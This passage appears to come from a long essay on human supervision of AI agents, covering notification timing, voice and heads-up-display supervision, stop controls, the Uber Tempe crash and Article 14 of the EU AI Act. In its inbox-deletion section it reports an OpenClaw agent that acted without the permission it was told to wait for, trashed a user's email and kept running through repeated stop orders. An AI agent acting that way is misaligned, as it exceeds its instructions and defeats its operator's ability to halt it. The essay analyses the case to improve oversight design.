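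Users of OpenAI's dot agent choose what it can do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can set "Custom Rules" and that a separate check runs before a dot acts. The dot asks users to approve sensitive actions, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). Users can reach it in ChatGPT, Slack or Teams, and OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), also lists text messages and voice calls.

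In *OpenAI's Dots* (2026), the technology writer John Voorhees reports that his dot asked for access to each tool only when a task needed it, and that these requests never felt like annoying interruptions. He had used it for only a few days, so fatigue would have had little time to set in. Everything the dot did went into one long conversation that he couldn't search, so an unanswered question from the morning could easily end up far above the afternoon's messages.

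OpenAI hasn't published how many proposals dots send or how many of them users accept. Those numbers would show whether a dot is closer to the ward before or after the change.

### Alerts, digests and silence

An immediate alert makes sense when the job can't continue or when a delay would make the harm worse, but it has to reach the operator. In the OpenAI forum post *Push Notifications for Permission Requests During Remote Sessions*, koenigpatrick asked for phone alerts when a task on a home or office computer stops for permission. Users could already approve such actions from their phones, but they had to keep opening the app to check for requests. A respondent on the forum promised to pass the suggestion on but gave no timeline.

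Other messages can wait for a digest. *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-week experiment with 237 people. Those who got their phone notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive, more productive and less stressed than those who got them as usual. Hourly batches helped little, and people who got no notifications became more anxious about missing something. The results are self-reports about ordinary phone messages, but they suggest that delivering notifications at a few predictable times a day works better than withholding them.

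Digests are slow for an agent that works around the clock. If they go out at 9 a.m., 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., and questions arise evenly day and night, the average question waits six hours. An operator who receives 20 approval requests in one digest may also be tempted to accept them all at once. Digests suit reports of finished work and low-stakes proposals better than questions that block a job. Some products leave the choice to the user. Optimizely's *Notification settings* offers desktop alerts that arrive even when its tab is closed. Adobe's *Notifications Agent* lets people change a daily digest to a weekly one or postpone a reminder for an hour.

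When nobody answers, the system can escalate. Companies that run online services do this for outages. If the engineer on call doesn't acknowledge an alert within a set time, the software contacts the next person on a list. An organisation could treat an agent's urgent questions the same way, if the second person has enough background to judge the request. Someone with a personal agent usually has no deputy, so the agent can only try a different channel, such as a text message after an unanswered alert in the app.

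The system also needs a rule for what to do when the operator doesn't reply. Claude Code refuses certain dangerous deletions if nobody answers within two minutes. In one of Cummings and Mitchell's drone interfaces, the computer fired if the operator didn't respond within 30 seconds. Treating silence as consent lets work continue, but the operator may not have seen the message, so it is defensible only for steps that are easy to undo.

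Holding the action is safer, and it doesn't have to stop the whole job. The bookkeeper's agent could finish matching the other invoices and save the email as a draft while it waits for an answer about the fee. It should avoid work that depends on the answer, because a wrong guess would spoil that work too. When approval comes, the agent has to check that the facts haven't changed. A price-match offer may have expired overnight, or a colleague may have changed the attachment since the operator last saw it.

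## Voice and heads-up displays: supervising away from the desk

An operator walking to a meeting can receive a notification through a phone, an earpiece or smart glasses, but has to answer it without a full screen. A voice-first display is designed for this situation. It speaks short status reports, shows a line or two of text readable at a glance, and accepts decisions by voice or gesture.

### Three agents and a walk

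Suppose the bookkeeper goes out to lunch wearing glasses with a small display and leaves three agents working. One matches April's invoices, one drafts reminders to customers who haven't paid, and one files receipts. The bookkeeper asks for a status report and hears: "Invoices, 180 of 214 matched. Reminders, one question. Receipts, stopped: the March folder won't open." The spoken report takes about nine seconds, and a line of text in the glasses, "1 running, 1 question, 1 stopped", stays visible afterward.

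The bookkeeper says "question" and hears that a customer, Harper, has paid half its bill. The glasses show two options, "draft now" and "wait until Friday". The bookkeeper says "Friday", and the voice repeats, "Harper's reminder waits until Friday." A mistake here would be easy to fix. The bookkeeper then tells the third agent to skip the March folder for now.

Before the bookkeeper gets back, the first agent finishes and requests permission to email the reconciliation to the auditor. A spoken request could give the correct recipient and file name but leave out a second sheet of salaries, as the approval card did in March. A cautious design would hold the email and add "1 for your desk" to the line of text.

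In the forum post *Voice-First Agent Supervision*, a user of the coding tool Cursor asked to manage a team of agents through a Bluetooth headset on a "coding walk". The sample commands include "Which solution do you recommend?" and "Continue with option B." An operator who gave those two commands in a row would be letting the agent review its own work. *The Voice-First AI Overlay* (Bruss, 2025) demonstrates software that listens to a foreign-language video call and displays translations and useful phrases. Both sources are evidence of demand for such interfaces, but neither includes a test of whether people can supervise agents with them.

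Smart glasses are on sale, but many have no display. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 models, of which six can show text and the other six have only voice output.

### A talking co-pilot or a better cockpit

The best-known argument for HUDs over talking assistants long predates language-model agents. Mark Weiser, who ran the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC, made it in a talk at the MIT Media Lab, *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?* (Weiser, 1992). He compared two ways to help a pilot avoid a collision. An agent acting as a co-pilot would watch the aircraft's systems and call out "collision, collision, go right and down". Weiser preferred a cockpit that constantly shows the surrounding airspace in the background, so that the pilot would no more hit another plane than walk into a wall. He called the importance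 of voice recognition a myth and conceded only that "voice may help a little, sometimes".

An actor dressed as a butler introduced the speakers at the Media Lab to illustrate the ideal of a computerised servant. In *Open House*, Weiser (1996) remembered the butler as fun up to a point, but also "distracting and intrusive".

Litt (2025), in *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs*, applied the idea to current software. His first example is a spellchecker, which gives the writer a new sense by underlining misspelled words rather than starting a conversation about them. His second is closer to supervision. Instead of asking an agent to fix a bug, he had AI build a debugger that showed how his program ran, which also let him spot other problems. An operator with such a display can see the program's behaviour directly and depends less on the agent's account of it.

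Both writers allow exceptions to the argument. Litt thinks routine, predictable work may suit an assistant, much as pilots leave straight and level flight to an autopilot. Weiser conceded that agents might be better at filtering information and controlling who could reach him. Software does this kind of filtering when it decides which notifications an operator gets.

A reply to Litt, *There's something in the water* (2025), objects that the cockpit comparison is out of date. Pilots now speak of a flying pilot and a pilot not flying, and both have active roles. This also fairly describes an agent and its operator. An operator who sees a mistake on a display still has to explain what the agent should do instead, and the agent may have questions, so delegated work needs conversation as well as a display.

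An experiment by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Meredith Krych supports both sides. One person told another how to build a model out of blocks. *Steering While It Speaks* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) reports that pairs who worked from a recording made about eight times as many errors as pairs who could talk but couldn't see the workspace. Seeing the builder's hands made the conversation more precise, with speakers often changing what they were saying mid-sentence.

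### What pilots miss with a HUD

Aviation has tested HUDs for decades. These are transparent panels in front of the pilot that show flight information, such as the horizon and altitude, over the view outside. Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, combined every study they could find that compared the same information shown on a HUD and lower in the cockpit. Pilots did better with the HUD on most tasks, including noticing events they had reason to expect, but on final approach they were worse at noticing entirely unexpected events.

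The time saved by a HUD can be small. Weintraub, Haines and Randle measured how long people took to make decisions about airspeed, altitude and the state of the runway. The HUD saved 80 to 90 milliseconds, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

In a 1980 simulator experiment, *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, eight airline pilots flew 18 approaches with a HUD and 13 with conventional instruments, in poor visibility, turbulence and wind shear. On one kind of approach, an obstacle appeared on the runway without warning. Pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the HUD and less than 2 seconds without it. They were also more likely to miss the obstacle altogether with the HUD, even though it was in the part of the view they were looking at. The experiment was weak evidence by itself because it had only eight pilots and the obstacle appeared rarely, but the meta-analysis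 found the same pattern across studies.

Researchers call this cognitive tunnelling, and it resembles the narrowed attention of people watching a desktop agent on manipulative websites. For an operator on foot, it creates two risks, the first of which is physical. *You Cannot Optimize What You Cannot Measure* (Janaka, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes GlassMessaging, a system that let people send messages 40% faster through smart glasses. But their error rate in the physical activity they were doing at the same time nearly quadrupled, from 0.9% to 3.4%, which a study of messaging alone would have missed.

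The other risk is that the operator misses a problem in the agents' work. Like a dashboard card, a status line such as "1 running, 1 question, 1 stopped" can't show that a staff list has ended up in the wrong workbook.

Fadden and colleagues also found that pilots did better with symbols that line up with what they represent outside, such as a runway outline drawn over the real runway. A spellchecker's underline similarly lines up with the misspelled word. Smart glasses lose this part of the benefit of a HUD when they show a status line about a workbook on a distant computer, because the line doesn't correspond to anything in the street. An overlay on the workbook itself would keep the benefit, but the operator would have to be looking at the workbook.

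### Sensible Agent: replying with a nod

Two research prototypes show what hands-free interaction with an agent is like in practice. Lee, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Sensible Agent*, built theirs at Google for an augmented-reality headset, which draws graphics over the wearer's view. The agent makes suggestions without being asked. When the wearer pauses or stares at something, the software takes a picture, and an AI model works out where the wearer is, whether their hands are full, how noisy it is and whether they are with other people. The model then chooses three things:

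- what to suggest, such as translating a menu;
- whether to present it as an icon, a yes-or-no question or a list of options;
- whether to show it, speak it or do both.

In a crowded museum, the wearer might see only an icon for information about a painting. In a familiar shop, a wearer in a hurry might hear an offer to read out their grocery list. The software also decides which kinds of reply to accept. For example, it turns off voice input in noisy places.

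| Reply | What the software accepts |
|---|---|
| Nod or shake of the head | Three or four changes of direction in a short time |
| Thumb up or down | A gesture held for one second |
| Spoken word | "Yes", "no" or a number, if the recogniser is at least 70% confident |
| "Mm-hm" or similar | A sound matched by a classifier trained on 30 examples each of "yes" and "no" sounds |
| Gaze | 3.5 seconds on one option, estimated from the direction of the head |

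Ten Google employees tried the system in everyday scenarios such as cooking, commuting and shopping, and compared it with an assistant they had to ask aloud for help. An experimenter triggered each system at the right moment.

| | Asking by voice | Sensible Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time per interaction | 16.4 s | 28.5 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 43.3 | 20.6 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 65.0 | 21.1 |
| Preference (1–7) | 3.8 | 6.0 |

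Interactions took 74% longer, but participants found them about half as demanding. One said, "I didn't even have to think to ask." That is helpful for everyday choices, such as what to order for lunch. But an operator is supposed to think about what to ask, and a system that supplies both the question and the possible answers also determines what the operator considers.

The reply methods would need changes before anyone used them for approvals. Half the participants said that selecting by gaze sometimes conflicted with reading, and they looked away to avoid accidental selections. An operator who read an approval card carefully could therefore accept the request by accident. Three participants wanted confirmation that the system had registered their reply. Lee and colleagues note that people may also send conflicting signals, such as nodding while saying "no", which their software doesn't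 reconcile. They didn't test any high-stakes tasks.

### VisionClaw: confirmation after the action

*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can browse the web, send messages, edit files and control household devices. The glasses have a camera, a microphone and speakers but no display. Gemini Live, a Google model, receives the sound and about one picture a second. When the wearer asks for a task, Gemini Live sends a description of it to OpenClaw, which carries it out and returns a result. The wearer then hears a spoken confirmation.

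In the system's basic cycle, the wearer gets the confirmation after the agent has already acted. The wearer can use it to see what to undo, if the action can be undone and the confirmation is correct.

Twelve people tried the system on four tasks: making a note from a receipt, drafting an email to the author of a printed paper, looking up a book and adding it to a shopping cart if its rating was high enough, and controlling a light bulb. They also did the tasks with OpenClaw on a phone, which couldn't see the objects, and with glasses that answered questions but left participants to do the work on a phone.

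| | VisionClaw | Agent on a phone | Glasses without an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 86 s | 98 s | 135 s |
| Tasks completed correctly, of 48 | 41 | 43 | 47 |
| Receipt notes correct, of 12 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 5.1 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Confidence that the task was done correctly (1–7) | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

VisionClaw was 13% faster on average than the agent on a phone and 37% faster than the glasses without an agent. The 13% is uncertain, because the two agents' times didn't differ significantly on any single task. VisionClaw got 7 of 48 tasks wrong, compared with 1 for the glasses alone. The differences in overall success weren't significant, but participants were just as confident with VisionClaw as with the glasses alone. Most of VisionClaw's errors came from misreading small print on receipts, which is easier to notice on a screen than by ear.

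The tasks were also fairly safe, because participants didn't have to send the email they drafted or buy the book they put in a cart.

Four of the researchers then used VisionClaw in their daily lives for an average of 13.8 days. They made 555 requests, averaging 3.2 tool calls each. They cleared email while brushing their teeth, saved research posters at conferences and ordered groceries by voice. The median response took 12.2 seconds, but waiting bothered them less than it did on a phone because they could carry on with what they were doing.

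The four people who had built the system were less comfortable handing over important jobs, and they checked purchases and emails to important contacts on a screen. They also had trouble telling whether a task was still running or had silently failed, and one compared giving the system a command to a "lottery". People who hadn't built it would probably find its failures even harder to interpret.

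### Assisting a wearer and supervising a fleet

Both prototypes test assistance to the wearer, which is easier than supervision in important ways. The wearer knows the job, which usually concerns something in front of them and ends within a minute or two. An operator with several agents has to judge work that has been going on elsewhere for an hour, and may have forgotten the instructions. Low workload and high preference ratings from wearers are therefore weak evidence of how well an operator would catch agents' errors.

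There appears to be no published controlled test of people supervising autonomous software agents by voice or through a HUD. Some recent studies come close:

- *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (2026) had people in headsets work with three simulated robots that searched an office and a hospital. A robot has a position on a map and a camera feed, which a coding agent lacks.
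- *Say It or Grab It?* (2026) recruited 24 people to test conversational control of the windows in a headset, so they were directing the interface and not an agent's work.
- *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026) compared smart-glasses assistants by having people rate recorded interactions. Watching a recording of a successful errand doesn't test whether the wearer could have stopped a bad one.

Janaka and colleagues found a similar gap in research on heads-up displays generally. Most studies use a single session under fixed conditions, and high-stakes monitoring in the background has the least evidence. They propose a test in which people do manual work while watching for rare hazards, over at least three sessions, and are scored on both missed hazards and interruptions. A test for operators could use the same design, with silent errors planted in the agents' work as the hazards.

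### The limits of speech

Listening is slower than reading. The times in the table are each report's length divided by an assumed speaking rate of 150 words a minute or by the reading speed of 238 words a minute that Long and colleagues cite.

| | One 300-word summary | Three summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Listening at 150 words a minute | 2 min | 6 min |
| Reading at 238 words a minute | 1 min 16 s | 3 min 47 s |
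| Listening at double speed | 1 min | 3 min |

Listening at double speed would be faster than reading on paper, if the listener could follow it while crossing a road. But total times understate the advantage of text, because a listener has to hear the words in order. If the important fact comes at the 200th word, someone listening at the normal rate hears it after 80 seconds, whereas a reader can skip to the file names or the error message.

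Speech is also transient. A spoken version of the Cumulative Consent Ledger's card would have to give the user's restriction and then the file's history, so the operator would have to remember the restriction while listening to the history.

Shorter reports save time, but shortening can change the meaning. Ouilhet Olmos studied this on himself with a spoken morning briefing of about five minutes. Overnight, an AI system wrote shorter, more general and longer, more detailed versions of each part, and automatic checks compared them with a list of claims and caveats. Across 392 candidate versions, the checks flagged 64 lost negations, 86 unsupported additions and 17 lost hedges. The checks may have been wrong in some cases, but a report that has turned "the backup did not finish" into "the backup finished" sounds as fluent as a correct one. All 15 alternative versions that he heard kept their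 claims and caveats, so checking can work, though it means rejecting many drafts.

The participant could also change the level of detail while the briefing played. Every command he gave during playback worked, but he gave none after the first week of the four-week study. His notes mention not wanting to break his train of thought, and controls he couldn't use while walking or exercising. He also asked twice for a visual sign of which level he was hearing. Because the only participant was also the builder and was travelling for part of the study, we can't tell which reason mattered most. But the study shows that a person may accept the level of detail they hear even when they could use a working control to get more.

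### Misheard approvals and bystanders

Software can also make errors when it turns the operator's speech into a command. Bruss gives the example of "I don't want this" transcribed as "I do want this", using a hypothetical error rate of 5% of words. If errors at that rate were independent, an eight-word instruction such as "Send it to the auditor, not the client" would contain at least one error about a third of the time. Most would be harmless, but if the software dropped "not", the agent could send the file to both.

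Suppose the system mistakes one in 200 spoken refusals for an approval, and leaking the salaries is again as bad as losing 50 hours of work. The expected loss per refusal would then be 15 minutes of work. If the system read back its interpretation before acting, and the operator caught nine in ten errors, the expected loss would fall to a minute and a half. VisionClaw's spoken confirmation can't provide this protection if it comes after the action.

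A read-back works best when it names the action and its object, as in "Sending April reconciliation to the auditor", because "Okay, approved" would sound the same even if the system had matched the answer to the wrong request. A refusal heard by mistake usually causes only a delay, so the system can accept any plausible "no" or "wait". It should require a clear, specific phrase for "yes" and treat a hum or a nod as no answer.

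Voice is also harder to use around other people. A colleague's "yes" to somebody else could approve a pending request unless the system recognises the operator's voice. Bystanders can overhear spoken reports, so reading out a payroll file on a train would cause the leak that the approval was meant to prevent. In Lee and colleagues' workshop with 12 Google staff, six mentioned places, such as libraries and cafés, where talking to an agent would be awkward. An operator who feels awkward may say "yes" just to end the exchange instead of asking a question aloud.

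Cameras affect people who never agreed to take part. Liu and colleagues point out that a passer-by may object more to glasses whose agent could identify and search for them than to glasses that only record. An operator who wants only status reports does not need a camera, and several of VisionClaw's uses, such as email briefings, worked with sound alone.

### Decisions that should wait for a screen

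A decision suits voice if the operator can understand it from a sentence or two and a wrong answer is easy to reverse. An operator out on a walk can therefore handle many of an agent's questions, but not most of its risky requests.

| Request | Where to answer it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a job, or leave a question until later | Anywhere | A mistake usually costs only time |
| Choose between two named options that are easy to change | By voice, with a read-back | The whole choice fits in a sentence |
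| Accept changed code, a contract or a spreadsheet | At a screen | The evidence is in the document |
| Send, pay, publish, permanently delete or grant access | At a screen | The operator may not be able to undo it |
| Discuss confidential details in public | At a screen, or later in private | Other people can hear |

The screen also has to show the evidence. A phone that displays "Send April reconciliation?" above two buttons has the same weakness as the spoken question. Liu and colleagues suggest synchronising a phone with the glasses so that the wearer can start a task by voice and check it visually, though they acknowledge that this brings back the dependence on a screen that the glasses were supposed to remove. For the bookkeeper, the request held over lunch should open with both sheets of the workbook in view.

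## Stopping an agent in time: a deleted inbox and a fatal road test

Once an agent is acting, the operator has only as long as the harm takes to happen. A stop control can prevent the harm if

time to notice + understand + decide + reach the control + have it take effect < time to irreversible harm.

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent mistakes a folder of 400 invoices for duplicates and starts deleting them. The bookkeeper needs 20 seconds to notice, 15 to understand, 5 to decide and 30 to get back to the laptop, and the agent's current command runs for another 10, for a total of 80 seconds. If the agent deletes ten files a second, the folder is empty after 40 seconds, but at two a second the bookkeeper saves 240 invoices. A late stop can't reduce the harm from a crash or a sent email, because all of it happens at once.

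### The inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that OpenClaw had been deleting her inbox and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that VisionClaw also uses. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and described her screenshot of the chat.

Yue had used the same routine on a small "toy" inbox for weeks. She then asked the agent to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The screenshot shows the agent running commands on her email. One has the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for a list of messages to keep. Another reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

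At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it kept running commands. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it hadn't stopped "until I killed all the processes on the host".

Yue says her instruction disappeared during compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long conversation nears that limit, OpenClaw compacts it by summarizing the older messages and keeping the recent ones. The full history stays on disk, so a user can scroll up and read an instruction that the model no longer receives. According to documentation from before the incident, OpenClaw announced compactions only in its "verbose" mode. Otherwise, users could see a count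 of compactions if they asked for the agent's status.

The explanation fits how the software works, but it is Yue's own diagnosis. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that nobody has published session logs or a post-mortem from the developers. Yue was also unsure about part of the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

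Other details come from commentators, and some conflict with her posts:

- **The number of emails.** Windows Central reports hundreds, and so does an AI-generated summary, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). IBTimes UK reports thousands.
- **"Root access".** Elon Musk joked about people giving OpenClaw root access to their lives, and IBTimes UK turned this into a claim that the agent had the highest level of control over the computer. The screenshot shows only ordinary email commands.
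- **Encouragement to be proactive.** CoClaw says Yue had encouraged this, whereas she wrote that she had tried to remove it.

It is also unclear how many emails Yue lost permanently. The agent's comments refer to trashing messages, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

### Four kinds of "no"

The OECD summary says the agent ignored Yue's commands, which suggests the model received them, but they may have been waiting in a queue. Four different controls can look the same in a chat window.

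| Control | When it takes effect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the agent's context | When the model follows it | Compaction drops it, or the model disregards it |
| Permission enforced by software | Before a command runs | Nobody switched it on, or the rule is too broad |
| Chat message to a busy agent | After the current step or the whole run | The harm is complete by then, or the model misjudges the message |
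| Stop control that bypasses the agent | As soon as the software recognises it | The wording doesn't match, or a background process keeps running |

Yue's instruction, "Don't action until I tell you to", was the first kind. OpenClaw also offered the second kind. *Exec approvals* (2026), in a version dated two days before Yue's post, describes a "safety interlock" that lets a command run only if the policy, a list of permitted commands and, optionally, the user all allow it. If it had covered her email commands, the deletions would have waited for approval no matter what the model had forgotten. Yue didn't explain in her posts how she had configured it.

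Her later messages were probably the third kind. In January, OpenClaw's default setting was "collect", which held messages that arrived during a run and delivered them together when the run ended. A copy of the documentation that openskynet stored in April gives the same default. If Yue hadn't changed the setting, the model would have received her orders to stop only after it had finished clearing the inbox.

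The fourth kind was available too. Someone replying on X, quoted by PC Gamer, pointed out that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run. Yue's screenshots don't show her sending it alone. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from the days after the incident, shows that the software had recognised only six words besides the command `/stop`: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". Each had to be the entire message, so "STOP" would have worked, but "STOP OPENCLAW" went to the agent as ordinary conversation.

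### What OpenClaw changed

The code change added about a dozen phrases and made the software ignore trailing punctuation. The next release added stop words in nine other languages and the phrase "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). Neither document mentions Yue, but together the changes cover all three of her orders.

| Sent | Yue's message | Recognised before | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|
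| 6:01 p.m. | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 p.m. | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 p.m. | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The match still has to be exact, and "stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. Exact matching keeps a message such as "don't stop until you've finished" from halting the agent. But an unnecessary stop, like a misheard spoken "no", does little harm, so the software should accept more phrases than it needs to.

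By July, the default for other messages had changed too. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes "steering", which passes a new message to the model after its current tool calls finish and before its next decision. The model gets the message sooner than if it had to finish the whole run, but steering doesn't interrupt a tool that is already running. If one command loops through the entire inbox, the message still arrives too late. Even when a message arrives in time, the model has to interpret it correctly.

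Even the real stop control ends only the current run and any helper agents that run has started. The documentation tells users to ask the agent to end background processes, so an operator who is trying to stop the agent has to rely on its cooperation.

### The road test

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the vehicle's data and cameras.

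| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Reaches about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
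| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Steers left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

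Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. After the delay, the system would brake if it could still prevent a crash within Uber's braking limit. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

The system took 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds after detection to register an emergency, and the delay took another 1.0, leaving the operator 0.2 seconds to respond to the alert. About 19 minutes earlier, she had needed 3 seconds to take over after a different alert. No reaction to the final alert could have stopped the SUV in time, because it needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph under full braking.

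An operator watching the road wouldn't have needed the alert. The SUV came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with the pedestrian in view. The NTSB calculates that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. It estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and respond. The actual operator began to steer about a second after she looked up, so most of the delay came before she noticed the pedestrian.

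Software could also have acted in time. The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber switched them off during tests because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 versions of the pedestrian's path and assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

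### Why the operator wasn't looking

A television show was streaming on the operator's phone throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators she had been using the vehicle's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no activity.

She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The Board called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and noted, as Endsley had, that people monitor automation less well as it becomes more reliable. It concluded that Uber hadn't adequately recognised this risk or developed effective countermeasures.

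Complacency may seem too mild a word for watching television at the wheel, and the Board also calls the distraction deliberate. It names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But Uber could have expected such behaviour. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, although it rarely checked the videos from driver-facing cameras and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and she had received a performance award in late 2017.

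Until autumn 2017, each test vehicle carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, reasoning that a new tablet had made the recording simpler. The change also allowed Uber to run more vehicles. The Board found that using one operator increased the demands on that person and removed a safeguard, since a second person might have seen the hazard or reminded the first to watch the road.

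When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in each vehicle. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera system now sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's safety systems on, removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms, though the top speed was now 25 mph instead of 45.

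### Different failures

The two operators ran out of time at different stages. Yue noticed the problem and understood it well enough to object, so an attention monitor wouldn't have helped her, but her messages had no effect. In Tempe, the operator could have overridden the automation at once with the steering wheel or brake, but looked up too late for even a better stop button to help.

Both designs also included a delay for a sensible reason. Uber's prevented unnecessary braking, and OpenClaw's queue prevented several messages from starting conflicting runs. In an emergency, both delays left the operator less time to act.

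The comparison is weak in other ways. The Tempe timeline comes from a federal investigation with data accurate to fractions of a second, while the inbox timeline comes from a screenshot with timestamps to the minute. A death can't be undone, but at least some of the emails may have been recoverable. Yue was using her own agent, whereas the Tempe operator was an employee whose company chose the staffing, software and supervision. An email agent can simply do nothing, but a car at 44 mph has to brake, and the operator has to decide whether to steer.

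### Making the budget work

**A stop control has to work from whatever device the operator is using.** OpenClaw has a Stop button in its web interface, but that is little use to someone supervising through a messaging app. The operator must also be on the gateway's list of permitted senders. All Things How warns that the gateway drops a `/stop` from anyone else. Yue's last resort worked because she owned the computer and was near it. When an agent runs in the cloud, the operator can't get to the machine, so the provider has to offer an equivalent way to shut the agent down.

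**A stop control should do the same thing every time.** In GitHub's command-line version of Copilot, the Esc key can refuse a permission request, remove a queued message or, if pressed twice within half a second, cancel the current operation. GitHub describes Ctrl+C as the "hard stop", which is easier to remember in a hurry. Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* distinguishes messages that join the agent's current work from those that wait, and Replit has a separate Stop button that interrupts the work. A good control would also confirm what it had stopped and list anything still running. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop function, but people can check whether one works in time only by trying it from a phone and timing it.

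**Stopping has to leave things in a safe state.** An agent that halts halfway through moving files may leave some in neither place. The software should finish or reverse the current step, cancel everything in the queue and block further tool calls until the operator allows them. OpenClaw cancels queued messages before it ends the active run, because otherwise the next one could start the agent again. When there is as little time as in the last second at Tempe, the software has to reach the safe state by itself, as Bainbridge advised for failures that unfold within seconds.

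**Undo gives the operator more time.** If an agent can move emails to the trash but can't empty it, the operator has weeks instead of seconds before the harm is irreversible. GitHub lets Copilot users roll back to an earlier point in a session. Outgoing emails need a delay because they can't be recalled once sent.

**Rate limits reduce the damage done before a stop.** The maximum safe rate is the loss the operator can accept divided by the time a stop takes. If stopping the agent takes five minutes and the operator can accept losing 50 emails, the agent should delete no more than ten a minute. Uber's lower speed limit worked the same way. At 25 mph, an SUV would take about 6.6 seconds to travel from the end of the curve to the crash site, and about 1.2 seconds to stop. By the NTSB's method, the operator would have about 5.4 seconds to start braking instead of 1.9.

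This would slow the agent down. At ten emails a minute, clearing 5,000 would take more than eight hours. An agent could instead move all of them at once to a folder marked for deletion, and the operator could check the folder before anything was permanently deleted.

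## Human oversight in law: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. For these systems, a stop control and several other parts of a supervisor's interface are legally required. The duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. If the bookkeeper's invoice agent were high-risk, the software company would be the provider and the bookkeeper's firm would be the deployer.

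### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Providers have to design a high-risk system, including its "human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system has to enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies.
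2. Stay aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The list covers three of the four conditions for meaningful control, which are noticing a problem, understanding it and having a control that works, but it doesn't mention the fourth, time. A stop button that took effect only after an agent had emptied an inbox would arguably match the wording of the fifth item, but it would defeat Article 14's stated aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

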